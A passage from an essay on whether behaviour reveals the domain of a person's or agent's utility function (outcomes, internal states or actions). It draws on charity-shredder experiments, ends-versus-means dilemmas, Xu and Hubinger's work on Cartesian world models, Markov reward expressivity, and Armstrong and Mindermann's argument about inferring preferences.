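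Suppose first that she cares only about consequences. Her expected utility is

p·u(w − d, d) + (1 − p)·u(w − k, k),

where the first number in each bracket is what she keeps and the second is what the charity gets. Her choice of d affects only the first term. Changing p makes that term count for more or less, but the d that maximises u(w − d, d) stays the same. If the envelope is unlikely to be opened, a gift is less likely to cost her anything and equally less likely to do any good.

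The result doesn't depend on expected utility. The proof in Chen and Schonger's *Supplementary Materials for Social preferences or sacred values* (2022) assumes only that her preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy *first-order stochastic dominance*: she prefers one lottery to another if, for every outcome, it gives her at least as good a chance of doing at least that well. Suppose that at some p she writes d rather than d′. If she strictly preferred the consequences of d′, writing d′ would have given her a better result if the envelope was opened and the same result if it was shredded, so she would have written d′. She must therefore like the consequences of d at least as much, and the same reasoning favours d at every other p. The weaker assumptions matter because people often violate the independence axiom. Cumulative prospect theory, a well-known account of how they do so,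 satisfies stochastic dominance, so the distortions it describes could not explain a gift that changes with p.

A pure follower of duty doesn't change her gift either. Chen and Schonger give her a *lexicographic* preference, which ranks options by duty first and uses consequences only to break ties. If her duty is to give exactly 5, she writes 5 at every p. If it is to give at least 5, she chooses among the permitted gifts by their consequences, and the argument above applies to that choice. Like the man who would not take even a tiny chance of lying, she will not give up any duty for the sake of something else.

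Now suppose she does trade them. She has an endowment of 10, and her utility is her own money plus 2√d, where the second part is the value of having decided to give d. She gets this value even if the envelope is shredded, so her expected utility is

p·(10 − d) + (1 − p)·(10 − k) + 2√d.

Raising d slightly costs her p per unit in expectation and gains her 1/√d per unit. These are equal when √d = 1/p, so her best gift is 1/p². She gives 1 when the decision is certain to count and 4 when it has an even chance of counting, because halving p halves the expected cost of any given gift but doesn't change the value she gets from the act of giving.

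| Person | p = 1 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values own money + 2√(what the charity receives) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has a duty to give 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Values own money + 2√(what she decides to give) | 1 | 1.56 | 4 | 10 |

The last entry is 10 rather than 16 because she has only 10 to give. When p = 1, the charity receives whatever she decides to give, so the first and third people behave identically. Their behaviour differs only when the donation might be shredded.

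A gift that varies with p rules out a pure concern for consequences, but a constant gift doesn't rule out a mixture of that concern and duty, since either motive alone may lead to the same gift. Some mixtures make the gift smaller at low p. This happens if duty alone would lead to a smaller gift than concern for consequences alone, and also under some more complicated utility functions.

### What people wrote in the envelopes

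Chen and Schonger ran the laboratory version in Zurich with 264 people aged 18 to 30. Most had 20 Swiss francs to divide between themselves and Doctors Without Borders. A wheel with 16 numbers determined whether each envelope was opened. Each participant faced only one probability of opening, either 3/16 or 15/16, and saw the shredder beforehand. The researchers destroyed the unopened envelopes, so they could analyse only the 71 they opened.

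On average, people gave 25% of their money when p was high and 38% when it was low. This estimate is imprecise because there were only 71 decisions. The difference in means was statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level. The difference in medians was significant at the 5% level.

In the online version, 902 participants divided 50 cents between themselves and the Red Cross, with a probability p of 100%, 67%, 33%, 5% or 1% that their decision would be carried out. The average gift rose from 18% at the highest probability to 27% at the lowest. Chen and Schonger describe the effect as a 33% increase because their regression line falls by 7.2 percentage points between p = 0 and p = 1, about a third of the average gift of 23%. The effect was significant at the 5% level, but p accounted for less than 1% of the variation in gifts. The researchers could also see every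 decision, including those that were not carried out, so some participants may have wanted to look generous to them.

Fairness could produce a similar pattern. Someone might want the charity's *expected* income to be 2 out of 10, whatever the odds. If the charity gets nothing when the envelope is shredded, she has to write 2 at p = 1 and 4 at p = 0.5. But if it gets all 10 when the envelope is shredded, she should write less as p falls. At p = 0.9, the chance of shredding already adds 1 to the charity's expected income, so she only has to write 1.11. Chen and Schonger therefore set k at zero for some participants and at the full amount for others. In the laboratory, lowering p raised the average gift from 28% to 40% when k was zero and from 20% to 34% when it was the full amount. This kind of fairness predicts a decrease in the second case. But the median gift differed between the two values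 of k, which neither a pure concern for consequences nor the simple mixture predicts, so fairness may have had some influence.

Another possible explanation is that people find thinking tiresome. When a decision will probably not count, a person may write down something that sounds decent instead of working out what she wants. If so, people should decide faster at low p. In the laboratory, they took about the same time at both probabilities. Online, they finished sooner when the decision was certain to count, the opposite of what this explanation implies, though the recorded time covered the whole session, including a typing task.

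A harder objection is that a woman who wrote "14 francs" remembers doing so even if the envelope is shredded, and she may think better of herself for it. The theorem requires that nothing she cares about depends on d once the envelope has been shredded, but her opinion of herself does. Chen and Schonger distinguish duty from self-image partly on the ground that economists often model self-image as an investment that brings benefits later. Such models leave out a pleasant feeling at the moment of writing. Like duty, that feeling would lead to larger gifts as p fell, because the expected cost of the gift would fall too. Chen and Schonger's results are therefore evidence against a utility function defined only over the world outside the person, but they don't show whether the missing part is {A} or {I}.

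An audience can reverse the effect. In a related experiment by Andreoni and Bernheim, the recipients were in the room, and people became more generous as their decision became more likely to take effect. Chen and Schonger attribute this to a wish to impress the recipients. The shredder experiment removed that motive because Doctors Without Borders knew nothing about the participants.

### Ends against means

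Participants in the shredder experiment could gain money for themselves, so selfishness was one of the motives that conflicted with duty. Bénabou and colleagues instead wanted to set duty against doing good. They recruited participants online from the University of Bonn's subject pool, most of them students, and analysed the choices of 548. They began with a simple choice between giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer and giving €2 to another participant, and 93% chose the charity. They then designed games in which participants had to do something objectionable to get the better result.

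| Game | What the better result required | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe | Paying €2 to someone who would otherwise withhold a €20 donation | 20% |
| Trolley | Diverting a donation that would save one life so that it saved three elsewhere | 22% |
| Group donation | Giving up a symbolic choice for a donation that others had already cancelled | 32% |
| Rule-following | Walking a cartoon figure through red lights | 37% |
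| Lying | Misleading another participant about which option paid him more | 39% |
| Statement | Declaring support for "the destruction of the environment" | 44% |

In the trolley game, €380 would treat five people with tuberculosis in one Indian state and save one life on average. A participant could redirect the money to another state, where the researchers would triple it, which would treat fifteen people and save three lives on average. In the statement game, the declaration was anonymous and the researchers promised not to use it for anything else, so its only effect was to send €15 to the charity rather than €2 to a participant. Only the rule-following game affected the participant's own earnings, because waiting at the lights cost money.

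Confusion is unlikely to explain the refusals. In a separate experiment, 122 people played versions in which the unobjectionable act also had the better result, and in each game between 88% and 96% chose it.

The trolley game also bears on Chen and Schonger's theory. The game was hypothetical for some participants, while for others each decision had a 10% chance of taking effect. A person who weighs duty against lives saved should be more likely to follow duty when no lives depend on her choice. But the refusal rates, 21% in the hypothetical version and 24% in the real one, did not differ significantly. Either these participants did not weigh duty against results in the way the donors seemed to, or they answered the hypothetical question as if it were real.

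### Does anyone have a deontological type?

Bénabou and colleagues found that people who refused to lie were hardly more likely to refuse to bribe, to divert the donation or to walk through red lights. These refusals should have been correlated if some people cared about duty in general and others about results, but no correlation between two of the games exceeded 0.19, and several were slightly negative. The same people were fairly consistent in ordinary tests of generosity, where most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.4.

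Participants showed little consistency across their six choices. Given the refusal rates in the table, about 9% of people would never refuse and about 28% would refuse exactly once if each person's choices were independent. The actual figures were about 10% and 27%. The few participants who always chose the better result therefore need not be committed consequentialists, since chance alone would produce about as many.

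The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, commissioned two reviews of this study and reports that David Hugh-Jones gave it 70 out of 100 and Valerio Capraro gave it 85. Both praised the approach but doubted it showed that deontological preferences are unstable in general. David Reinstein, who wrote the summary, questioned the games. He thought that giving a participant €2 was nothing like bribing a public official, and that the lie was more like bluffing at poker. Capraro (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Ends versus Means"*, adds that the tuberculosis dilemma may misrepresent Kant's categorical imperative. Luca Henkel told The Unjournal that the researchers would use the reviews in a new version of the paper.

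In Conway and Kahane's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Paul Conway argues that moral dilemmas cannot be used to determine whether laypeople are deontologists or utilitarians, though they can help to show the psychological processes behind moral judgements.

Capraro's other objection, which matters most for utility functions, is that there are many deontological rules, and people may hold some firmly and others not at all. A man can object strongly to lying but see nothing wrong with paying someone to do the right thing. His choices would look erratic to a researcher measuring devotion to duty, even though his preferences never changed.

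In terms of a utility function, Bénabou and colleagues' results count against a single number that sets how much a person cares about rules. They don't count against

U(e, a) = W(e) − K_lie(a) − K_bribe(a) − K_statement(a) − …,

where W measures how good the results are and each K is the person's own penalty for one kind of act. This function can be perfectly stable and still produce uncorrelated choices. The disadvantage is that it predicts very little. With a separate penalty for each of the six games it fits any pattern of answers, and it provides no forecast for a seventh game until someone has measured a seventh penalty.

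Bénabou and colleagues suggest instead that people have only vague views about what their preferences in such conflicts should be, so small cues can sway them. If so, no fixed set of penalties would be correct even for a single kind of act. Repeating the same dilemma would help to decide between these accounts. Stable penalties imply that a person who refuses to lie today will refuse next month for a similar gain, whereas vague preferences imply that new wording could change her mind. The study includes one such comparison, because participants also answered the traditional trolley problem in a session a week before or after the tuberculosis version. The correlation between the two was 0.50, far higher than between any two different games. People therefore seem to have moderately stable attitudes to at least this kind of act, though this is evidence from only one dilemma, and one of its two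 versions was always hypothetical.

### Habit and weakness of will

Some actions seem to attract people only when they are tired, distracted or tempted. One way to write a utility function for such a person, with Xu and Hubinger's domain {E, I, A}, is

U(e, i, a) = m(i)·W(e) + (1 − m(i))·H(a),

where W(e) is the value of the result, H(a) is the pull of the action itself, and m(i) runs from 0, when she acts purely from habit, to 1, when she attends only to results.

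Suppose a man turns left out of his street every weekday to drive to work. On Saturday he wants to take his daughter to the swimming pool, which is to the right. Reaching the pool is worth 10 to him, reaching the office is worth nothing, and the habit of turning left has a pull of 6. If m is the weight on outcomes and 1 − m is the weight on habit, he turns right when 10m is greater than 6(1 − m), or when m is above 0.375. If he is alert and m is 0.9, they go swimming. If he is absorbed in a conversation and m is 0.2, turning left scores 4.8 against 2 for turning right, and he drives to the office.

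A distracted driver may turn left towards his office when he meant to go somewhere else. A utility function over actions describes where he drives, but it would be odd to say that he values turning left, since he would be annoyed to find himself at the office. He has an action-based utility function in the behavioural sense when distracted, but he may have no preference about turning left in the mechanistic sense. Someone who keeps a promise also does the same thing whatever the result, but she would do it with her full attention and would endorse it if asked.

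A habit may come from past rewards. A simple learning rule gives each action a stored value Q and updates it after each outcome by Q ← Q + α·(r − Q), where r is the reward received and α sets the speed of learning. If turning left has long brought a reward of 10, its stored value is about 10. If the office then moves and turning left brings no reward, the value falls by a tenth on each trip when α is 0.1, and is still above 5 after six trips. Until the value fades, the man behaves as if he valued the turn for its own sake, though its value came only from past rewards. Such a habit fades once the action is no longer rewarded, whereas a sense of duty may persist.

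Some psychologists explain part of morality in the same way. They argue that people recoil from hitting someone, even when the blow would do no harm, because hitting has usually led to bad results. This may explain some of the discomfort people feel about harmless acts, but it does not easily explain why people judge the same act with the same result differently depending on whether the harm was a means or a side effect.

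Weakness of will differs from habit because the person knows, as she acts, that she is going against her own judgement. A woman who has decided to stop biting her nails may watch herself do it during a tense film. If she paints them with a bitter varnish before leaving home, she is trying while calm to restrict what she does when tense, as the hiker would have paid in July to rule out the August climb. This precaution is good evidence that the biting doesn't reflect what she wants overall. Many other lapses involve feelings more than actions. A smoker who gives in at a party probably wants relief from a craving, so {I} describes her better than {A} does.

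Changing internal states might also explain some of the inconsistency in the ends-versus-means games. Someone with a stable function over the domain {E, I, A} could refuse to lie when she was alert but lie half an hour later when she was tired. A researcher who chose m after seeing each decision could make this explanation fit any set of answers. Testing it would require a separate measure of the person's state, such as how long she had slept or how well she did on an unrelated attention task.

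## Whether behaviour can show which description is right

A utility function can fit almost anything a person does if its domain can be chosen freely. In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Xu and Hubinger argue that one usually cannot tell the domain of an agent's utility function from the agent's behaviour.

### Three ways to rewrite Alice

Xu and Hubinger use the example of a different Alice, who cares about the world around her. She refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality, doesn't take drugs to change how she feels, and would give up her life for someone she loves. They rewrite her utility function three times without changing what she does.

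The first version is defined over observations, since Alice has no other source of information about the world. With this change alone, she would enter virtual reality, where she could see whatever she liked. This version therefore includes a patch that makes her intensely dislike the observation of entering the simulation.

The second version assigns utilities to internal states instead of observations. This is possible because two observations can lead Alice to act differently only if they leave her in different internal states. But it makes drugs attractive, so the model adds a penalty, an intense dislike of the state of having decided to take them. The penalty has to apply at the moment of decision because the drug might leave her in exactly the state that real good news would have produced, and a function over internal states must give identical states the same value. It must also be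 large enough to outweigh the drug's benefits. If calm is worth 1 a day and the drug would keep her calm for 1,000 days, any penalty below 1,000 leaves the drug more attractive than doing nothing.

The third version defines utility over both internal states and actions. Alice will have no internal states after she dies, so Xu and Hubinger give her immense utility for the act of saving her loved one when she believes that person is in danger. They rule out a function over actions alone because she doesn't always do the same thing.

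However, "saving someone's life" describes an action by its result. *Objects of revealed preference* discusses a similar case, in which an apple might be made of wax. We should describe the person's option as taking the thing that looks like an apple, because she can do that whether or not it is real. Likewise, Alice can run towards a burning house whether or not she will save anyone. If she gets the utility only when the rescue succeeds, her utility function depends on the state of the world after all.

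Xu and Hubinger also give a general recipe. A policy is a rule that says which action an agent takes in each situation. For any policy that picks a single action a in each internal state i, let

U(i, a) = 1 if the policy picks a in i, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that maximises this function one step at a time will follow the policy exactly, whatever the policy is.

The recipe needs adjusting for an agent that looks further ahead. Suppose Alice's policy is to run into the fire, and she adds up utility over the rest of her life, giving each step 0.9 times the weight of the one before. If she runs in, she gets 1 and then dies. If she stays outside, she gets 0 now but can follow the policy at every later step, for a total of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. She would maximise her utility by staying outside, so the function doesn't describe her sacrifice. The problem disappears if she gets 0 for following the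 policy and −1 for each departure from it, because living longer then can't increase her total.

### A rewriting that needs no patches

Patches can also fail when a new option appears. Suppose the Alice whose sister is ill gets a utility of 1 from a good message and loses 1 if she sees herself install the message filter. Her choices among the original options then match those of environment-based Alice. But if the clinic offers to install the filter free with the treatment, the patched Alice refuses the package, while environment-based Alice doesn't mind either way.

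| Option | Sister well | Good message, with the patch | Estimate from her whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Filter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pill | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Treatment with filter | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The last column uses Alice's whole history h, meaning everything she has observed and done. If W(e) is the value she places on state e of the world, let

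V(h) = Σ P(e | h)·W(e).

V(h) is the expected environment-based utility given the history. If she buys only the treatment, she learns from the hospital's message whether her sister is well, so V(h) is then either 1 or 0 and averages 0.8. If she also has the filter, she learns nothing from the message and V(h) is always 0.8. After the pill, V(h) is 0 because her history includes taking the pill and receiving bad news.

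By the law of total expectation, the average of V(h) over the histories any policy might produce equals the average of W(e) over the states it might produce. The law applies because Alice's actions can depend on the world only through what she has observed, so once we know h, her policy gives no further information about e. The two functions therefore rank all policies the same way, and V needs no special penalty for filters or drugs. V(h) also covers what happens after death. The man who leaves his house to his niece will never see her living there, but his history up to his death can be used to estimate how she will fare.

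V(h) requires a larger domain than T = {O} in Xu and Hubinger's notation, which allows only a single moment's observation. V(h) also contains W and a model of how the world works. Like the utility function of Hibbard's agent, it depends on observations only as evidence about the world, so if Alice maximises it, she still cares about her sister's health.

### The switch and the varied action

Xu and Hubinger think behaviour can rule out some domains in special cases. Suppose the environment is one switch, which the agent can toggle or leave alone. If the agent always toggles it, they say, its utility function can't be purely environment-based, because an agent that preferred one position would stop there. Similarly, an agent that ever varies its action can't have a purely action-based utility function if the same actions stay available, because an agent with such a function would keep repeating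 its favourite action.

A commenter on the post objected that a constant utility function makes every action optimal, so no record of behaviour can rule out any domain. Xu and Hubinger dismissed ties in a footnote because they have measure zero, meaning that utilities drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never be equal. But human utility functions aren't random draws. Action-based Alice, for instance, gives the treatment, the filter and the pill the same utility of 0. A reply in the comments assumed that every possible course of events has a different total utility, but admitted that this is probably false of a simple function over world states.

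The exceptions have another problem, because utility in the post can depend on the time t. Suppose a lighthouse keeper toggles her lamp every second, and it is off at time 0. Let her utility at time t be 3^(−t) if the lamp is on at an odd second or off at an even one, and 0 otherwise. Her only optimal policy is then to toggle the lamp every second. Every sequence of lamp positions has a different total utility, so the assumption of distinct utilities doesn't exclude this function. Her utility function is purely environment-based, and she has an ordinary goal, to make the lamp flash.

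The same method works for actions. A utility function defined only over actions fits any record of a person's behaviour if it assigns 3^(−t) to whatever she did at time t.

The switch exception still holds if time enters only through discounting, so that U(e, t) = γ^t·u(e). If the keeper prefers the lamp on, she then prefers it on at every moment and will leave it on. Both exceptions also hold if we know what the agent would have done in different circumstances. If the keeper would also have toggled a lamp that was on at time 0, she wants it on at time 1 in one case and off in the other, and a function of the lamp's position and the time can't rank each strictly above the other. Likewise, if someone would take an umbrella at eight o'clock in the rain but leave it at home at eight o'clock in dry weather, no function of action and time can explain this unless she is indifferent between the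 two.

Nobody can observe the same person at the same moment under two different conditions, so experimenters assign people to conditions at random and compare the groups, as Chen and Schonger did with their envelopes. These comparisons show how circumstances affect people's choices on average, but not any one person's whole policy.

### What a reward for each step cannot express

Limiting how utility can depend on the past also makes it easier for behaviour to contradict a model. A *Markov reward function* depends on the present state and action, and sometimes on the next state, but not on earlier history. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward function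 can express.

One of their examples has the structure of the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. To put it in human terms, suppose a woman visits her father one weekend and her mother the next, in turn, and always brings flowers or chocolates. She wants to bring flowers to one parent and chocolates to the other, but doesn't care who gets which. Let f₁ and c₁ be the rewards for bringing her father flowers or chocolates, and f₂ and c₂ the rewards for her mother. Leaving discounting aside, the policies are worth:

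- flowers for him and chocolates for her: f₁ + c₂;
- chocolates for him and flowers for her: c₁ + f₂;
- flowers for both: f₁ + f₂;
- chocolates for both: c₁ + c₂.

Whatever rewards we choose, the two acceptable policies' rewards add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both be better than the other two. A similar problem arises if the task is to keep walking across a grid in any one direction. No reward function defined over positions and moves makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

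The woman's wish is easy to express if the state includes her memory of the last gift, since she can then receive a reward of 1 for bringing something different. So whether her behaviour has a Markov reward function depends on what we include in the state. Abel and colleagues didn't use rewards over whole histories, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly that learning such a reward would be very difficult.

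Abel and colleagues randomly generated tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks were inexpressible, and the proportion rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them.

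*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a Markov reward function can express tasks in three further classes: tasks with several objectives, tasks in which risk matters, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. For example, someone who wants to always be able to go home, even if she never goes, has a modal preference.

None of this contradicts the recipe U(i, a), which only has to fit the one policy a person follows. The impossible cases mostly involve comparisons between policies, including ones the person never follows. An observer who sees the woman bring her father flowers and her mother chocolates every time could explain it with a reward for each gift, and would never learn that she would have been just as happy giving her father the chocolates and her mother the flowers.

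### Does maximising utility mean anything?

If every behaviour maximises some utility function, saying that a person maximises utility seems uninformative. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, makes this point about artificial intelligence. He is replying to the argument that a highly intelligent system must pursue goals because it would otherwise violate the axioms of expected utility theory. He constructs a utility function that fits any policy by setting U(h, a) to 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and to 0 otherwise. Under this function, even a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility.

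Shah sees the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as useful for working out how an agent with uncertain beliefs and consistent preferences should choose. But it places little restriction on behaviour when the outcomes are whole histories. In a world without chance, the axioms require only transitive preferences, and an observer who sees one history happen can always say that the agent ranks it above those that didn't.

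In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) compares treating outcomes as momentary states of the world with treating them as *trajectories*, meaning everything that happens from beginning to end. Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If her utility depends on which city she is in, she has wasted $150, because she could have stayed where she was. But if it depends on the trajectory, she may have paid for a round trip she enjoys.

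Restricting utility to momentary states would make the theory easier to refute, but it would exclude goals that people plainly have. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. There may be no single moment when the world contains enough evidence to show whether she has succeeded, since the records may be lost or false. He credits Shah with the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing she had played the rest. Ngo thinks deontologists also care more about trajectories than about states.

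Even with utility over states, we can remove any inconsistency by distinguishing states finely enough, as in Thoma's cycle of preferences, where the traveller returns to San Francisco a little older and with memories of the trip. In practice we ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later, we say she changed her mind or was inconsistent, not that she prefers ice creams she has already refused. Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, although he stood by the main argument.

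Philosophers' rules for dividing outcomes apply to this dispute. Broome's rule distinguishes two outcomes only if it is reasonable to prefer one to the other, so the theory can rule out some behaviour. The rule would let us distinguish coming home after a day out from never having left, but not two evenings at home that differ only in the pattern of static on the television. Dreier's rule would distinguish the two evenings if the woman herself preferred one pattern. But if we infer that preference from the choice we are trying to explain, the theory will again fit almost any behaviour.

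In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah and thinks these arguments do give advanced AI systems some tendency to become goal-directed, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A traveller who cares about her savings has a reason to stop paying for circular trips she doesn't enjoy. But this reason depends on what she cares about, and making the trip doesn't show whether she enjoyed it.

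### What experiments have to assume

The experiments on charity and medical tests can be reinterpreted in the same way. Donors who wrote down larger gifts when the paper was more likely to be shredded might have valued the ink on the shreds, which is part of the outside world. A woman who refuses a free medical test might value a world in which a laboratory report stays unread. These explanations are absurd, but the choices alone don't rule them out, so researchers have to decide in advance which differences between outcomes can matter to people.

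Researchers also have to know what people believe about their options. In an example from *Objects of revealed preference*, someone who chooses a cup of petrol because they mistake it for water doesn't prefer petrol. Researchers must also assume that a person's preferences stay the same from one choice to the next, or that randomly assigned groups have similar preferences.

Under these assumptions, a patch can turn out to be wrong. If Alice refuses the filter because she dislikes seeing herself install it, she should also refuse it when it comes free with the treatment, and be more willing to accept it if someone else installs it out of her sight. If she refuses it because it doesn't help her sister, neither change should make a difference. Someone can invent another patch after each result, but the function over her sister's health will have predicted all the results without one.

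### Choosing the simplest description

Xu and Hubinger themselves use simplicity to choose between descriptions that fit the same behaviour. They compare the problem with finite automata, which are machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and symbol determine the next state. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states, and it accepts the string if any path ends in an accepting state. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic counterpart that accepts the same strings, so we can't tell from a machine's responses which kind it is.

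The equivalent deterministic automaton may be far larger, though. For example, a nondeterministic automaton with 11 states can accept exactly those strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is 1. A deterministic one needs 1,024 states, because it has to keep track of the last ten symbols. Xu and Hubinger would call a machine nondeterministic if that is the simpler way to describe it. Similarly, they would call an agent environment-based if the simplest utility function that explains its behaviour is one over the environment.

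Environment-based utility is much simpler than a function over observations that relies on separate patches for the filter, virtual reality and a friend who tells comforting lies. It is barely simpler than V(h), which needs no patches. Any model that predicts Alice's choices has to include her beliefs, so V(h) adds only an instruction to average W over them. Simplicity therefore counts strongly against the patched function and barely against V(h), but V(h) already describes someone who cares about her sister.

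The simplest description isn't always the one about the environment. A refusal to lie is easy to write as a penalty on one kind of action, whereas a function over momentary world states would have to rank those states by what they record about the person's past statements. For the thermostat, simplicity can't settle whether the utility function is over observations or internal states. Xu and Hubinger also acknowledge that they don't know which measure of simplicity is right. A description that is short in one language can be long in another, and in a language with a single word for "calm" and none for "health", a different description of Alice would be the shortest.

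### Preferences or mistakes

People also make mistakes, so a model of their behaviour has to say how they choose as well as what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents a person by a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her *planner*, which takes a reward function and produces a policy that includes any errors she tends to make. Even if we know her policy π completely, we know only that p(R) = π.

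Many pairs satisfy this equation. Here are some that fit Alice's purchase of the treatment equally well:

| Planner | Reward function | Why she buys the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly rational | Her sister's recovery is good | It will probably work |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She values buying it |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates buying it and always does what she hates |
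| Acts the same whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | No reason |
| The first planner, with every reward reversed | Her sister's recovery is bad | She wants her sister ill and gets it systematically wrong |

The second row is the recipe U(i, a) again. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like those in the second, third and fourth rows degenerate, and prove that preferring simpler pairs doesn't eliminate them. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given the simplest pair that fits the policy, a few extra lines of code can apply its planner to its reward function to obtain the policy, and a few more can turn that policy into any of the degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few lines, so we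 can't use simplicity to determine whether Alice wants her sister well or ill. The proof assumes a programming language in which these basic operations are short.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that any pair we would accept as reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the person's biases exactly. For example, one study found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. To describe this bias fully, we would have to specify how strong it is for each person and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that a judgement about somebody's rationality contains information that isn't in her behaviour.

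One reply is that the same argument would apply to physics, where few people conclude that simplicity is no guide. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one could replace any such explanation with a "law" that produces the same events whatever the initial conditions are. This reply only partly answers the argument, because the laws and initial conditions may well be the shortest way to generate what happens in the universe, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that wants and biases are the shortest way to generate what a person does.

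If they are wrong about that, a better reply is to look at how the shortest program works. Suppose the most compact way to generate Alice's policy is to simulate a woman who wants her sister to recover and reasons imperfectly. A program for a degenerate pair would then contain that simulation, and anyone who read the program would find her concern for her sister in it. The degenerate reward function would only relabel the result, so we would have good reason to prefer the account that the program uses to generate the policy.

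Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as approximately rational. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Economists make one when they assume that choices reveal preferences, and researchers make another when they assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones. The second assumption allows for random mistakes, but someone who repeatedly makes the same mistake will look as if she wants the result.

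This affects the choice of domain because a mistake in one domain can look like a preference in another. De Brigard attributed people's reluctance to leave an experience machine to status quo bias, which is a bias in the planner. The same answers would also fit a person who plans perfectly and dislikes the act of abandoning the life she has. The man who drove to his office on a Saturday would say he had made a mistake, but De Brigard's participants might well endorse their reluctance, which would make it much less clear that it was a mistake.

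### Evidence from inside the head

The constructions so far preserve a person's choices but not the process that produces them, so evidence from the brain could distinguish between accounts that agree about every choice. Suppose researchers found activity in Alice's brain that reliably rose with how much she valued the option she was considering, and then asked her to think about the pill. It would support environment-based utility if the activity stayed low when she expected her sister to remain ill, and internal-state-based utility if the activity rose with the calm she expected to feel.

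To tell whether she cares about her sister being well or about the signal in her brain that represents it, we would need options that separate the two, like the pill. She would also have to know about the difference when she evaluates them. Finding the signal wouldn't be enough, because any representation in her brain is an internal state, whatever she cares about.

Similar evidence could help test Keramati and Gutkin's model, in which an animal estimates a food's effect on its body from the taste. If a hungry animal's brain responded as strongly to a calorie-free sweet drink as to sugar, even after long experience of both, the taste itself would seem to be rewarding. If the response faded as the animal learned that the drink didn't nourish it, the animal would more likely be using the taste as evidence about its body.

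Humans may not have a single utility function. Shah points out that a function an agent represents explicitly has to be relatively simple. A human brain might instead contain many separate processes for imagining outcomes, storing the value of familiar actions and responding directly to pain. The most accurate description would then combine several domains or use different functions in different situations.

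Recordings would not remove the need for normative assumptions either. If a brain process selects the option with the most activity, that activity could mark what the person wants most or, with the labels reversed, what she wants least. We choose the first reading because we assume people generally try to get what they want. This very modest assumption excludes the perverse Alice who hates everything she does.

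### How people explain each other

In everyday life people make stronger assumptions than this. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, argue that from a young age people expect others to choose whatever brings the greatest reward after subtracting the cost of getting it. One can write this as

U(s, a) = R(s) − C(a),

where R(s) is the reward of the state a person reaches and C(a) is the cost of the action she takes to reach it. In Xu and Hubinger's notation, its domain is {E, A}.

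This assumption lets an observer infer how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. Suppose a girl can have an apple from the table, which takes 1 unit of effort, or a biscuit from a high shelf, which takes 3. If she climbs up for the biscuit, then R(biscuit) − 3 is greater than R(apple) − 1, so she values the biscuit more than 2 units above the apple. If the biscuit had been on the table and the apple on the shelf, she could have taken the biscuit even while valuing the apple more, as long as the difference was less than 2 units. Taking the biscuit is therefore stronger evidence that she prefers it when it is the harder one to reach.

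The calculus doesn't specify why the biscuit is rewarding. The girl may want its taste or the pleasure of eating it, and people who say that "she wants the biscuit" seldom need to distinguish these. It is also unclear whether the cost is a fact about her action, since she may dislike climbing only because it tires her. Duties are harder to fit into the calculus. It could explain why Alice visits her sister when a paid companion would do just as well only if C(a) were negative for keeping a promise, so that the act itself counted as a benefit.

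Still, the calculus is a plausible example of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think people must have. It is simple, and it excludes their degenerate pairs by ruling out perverse planners and rewards tailored to each thing a person does. But its success in daily life is weak evidence about the utility function's domain, because most everyday choices are like Alice's purchase of the treatment. Her refusals of the filter and the pill are stronger evidence that she wants her sister to be well, because that assumption predicts both refusals, while the alternatives need a new assumption to explain each one.

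## What can be inferred from choices, and what carries over to new circumstances

A utility function can fit everything a person has done so far and still fail to predict what she will do when her circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields in its title, both of which estimate preferences from sequences of choices. Dynamic discrete choice is a branch of econometrics that studies repeated decisions among a limited number of options.

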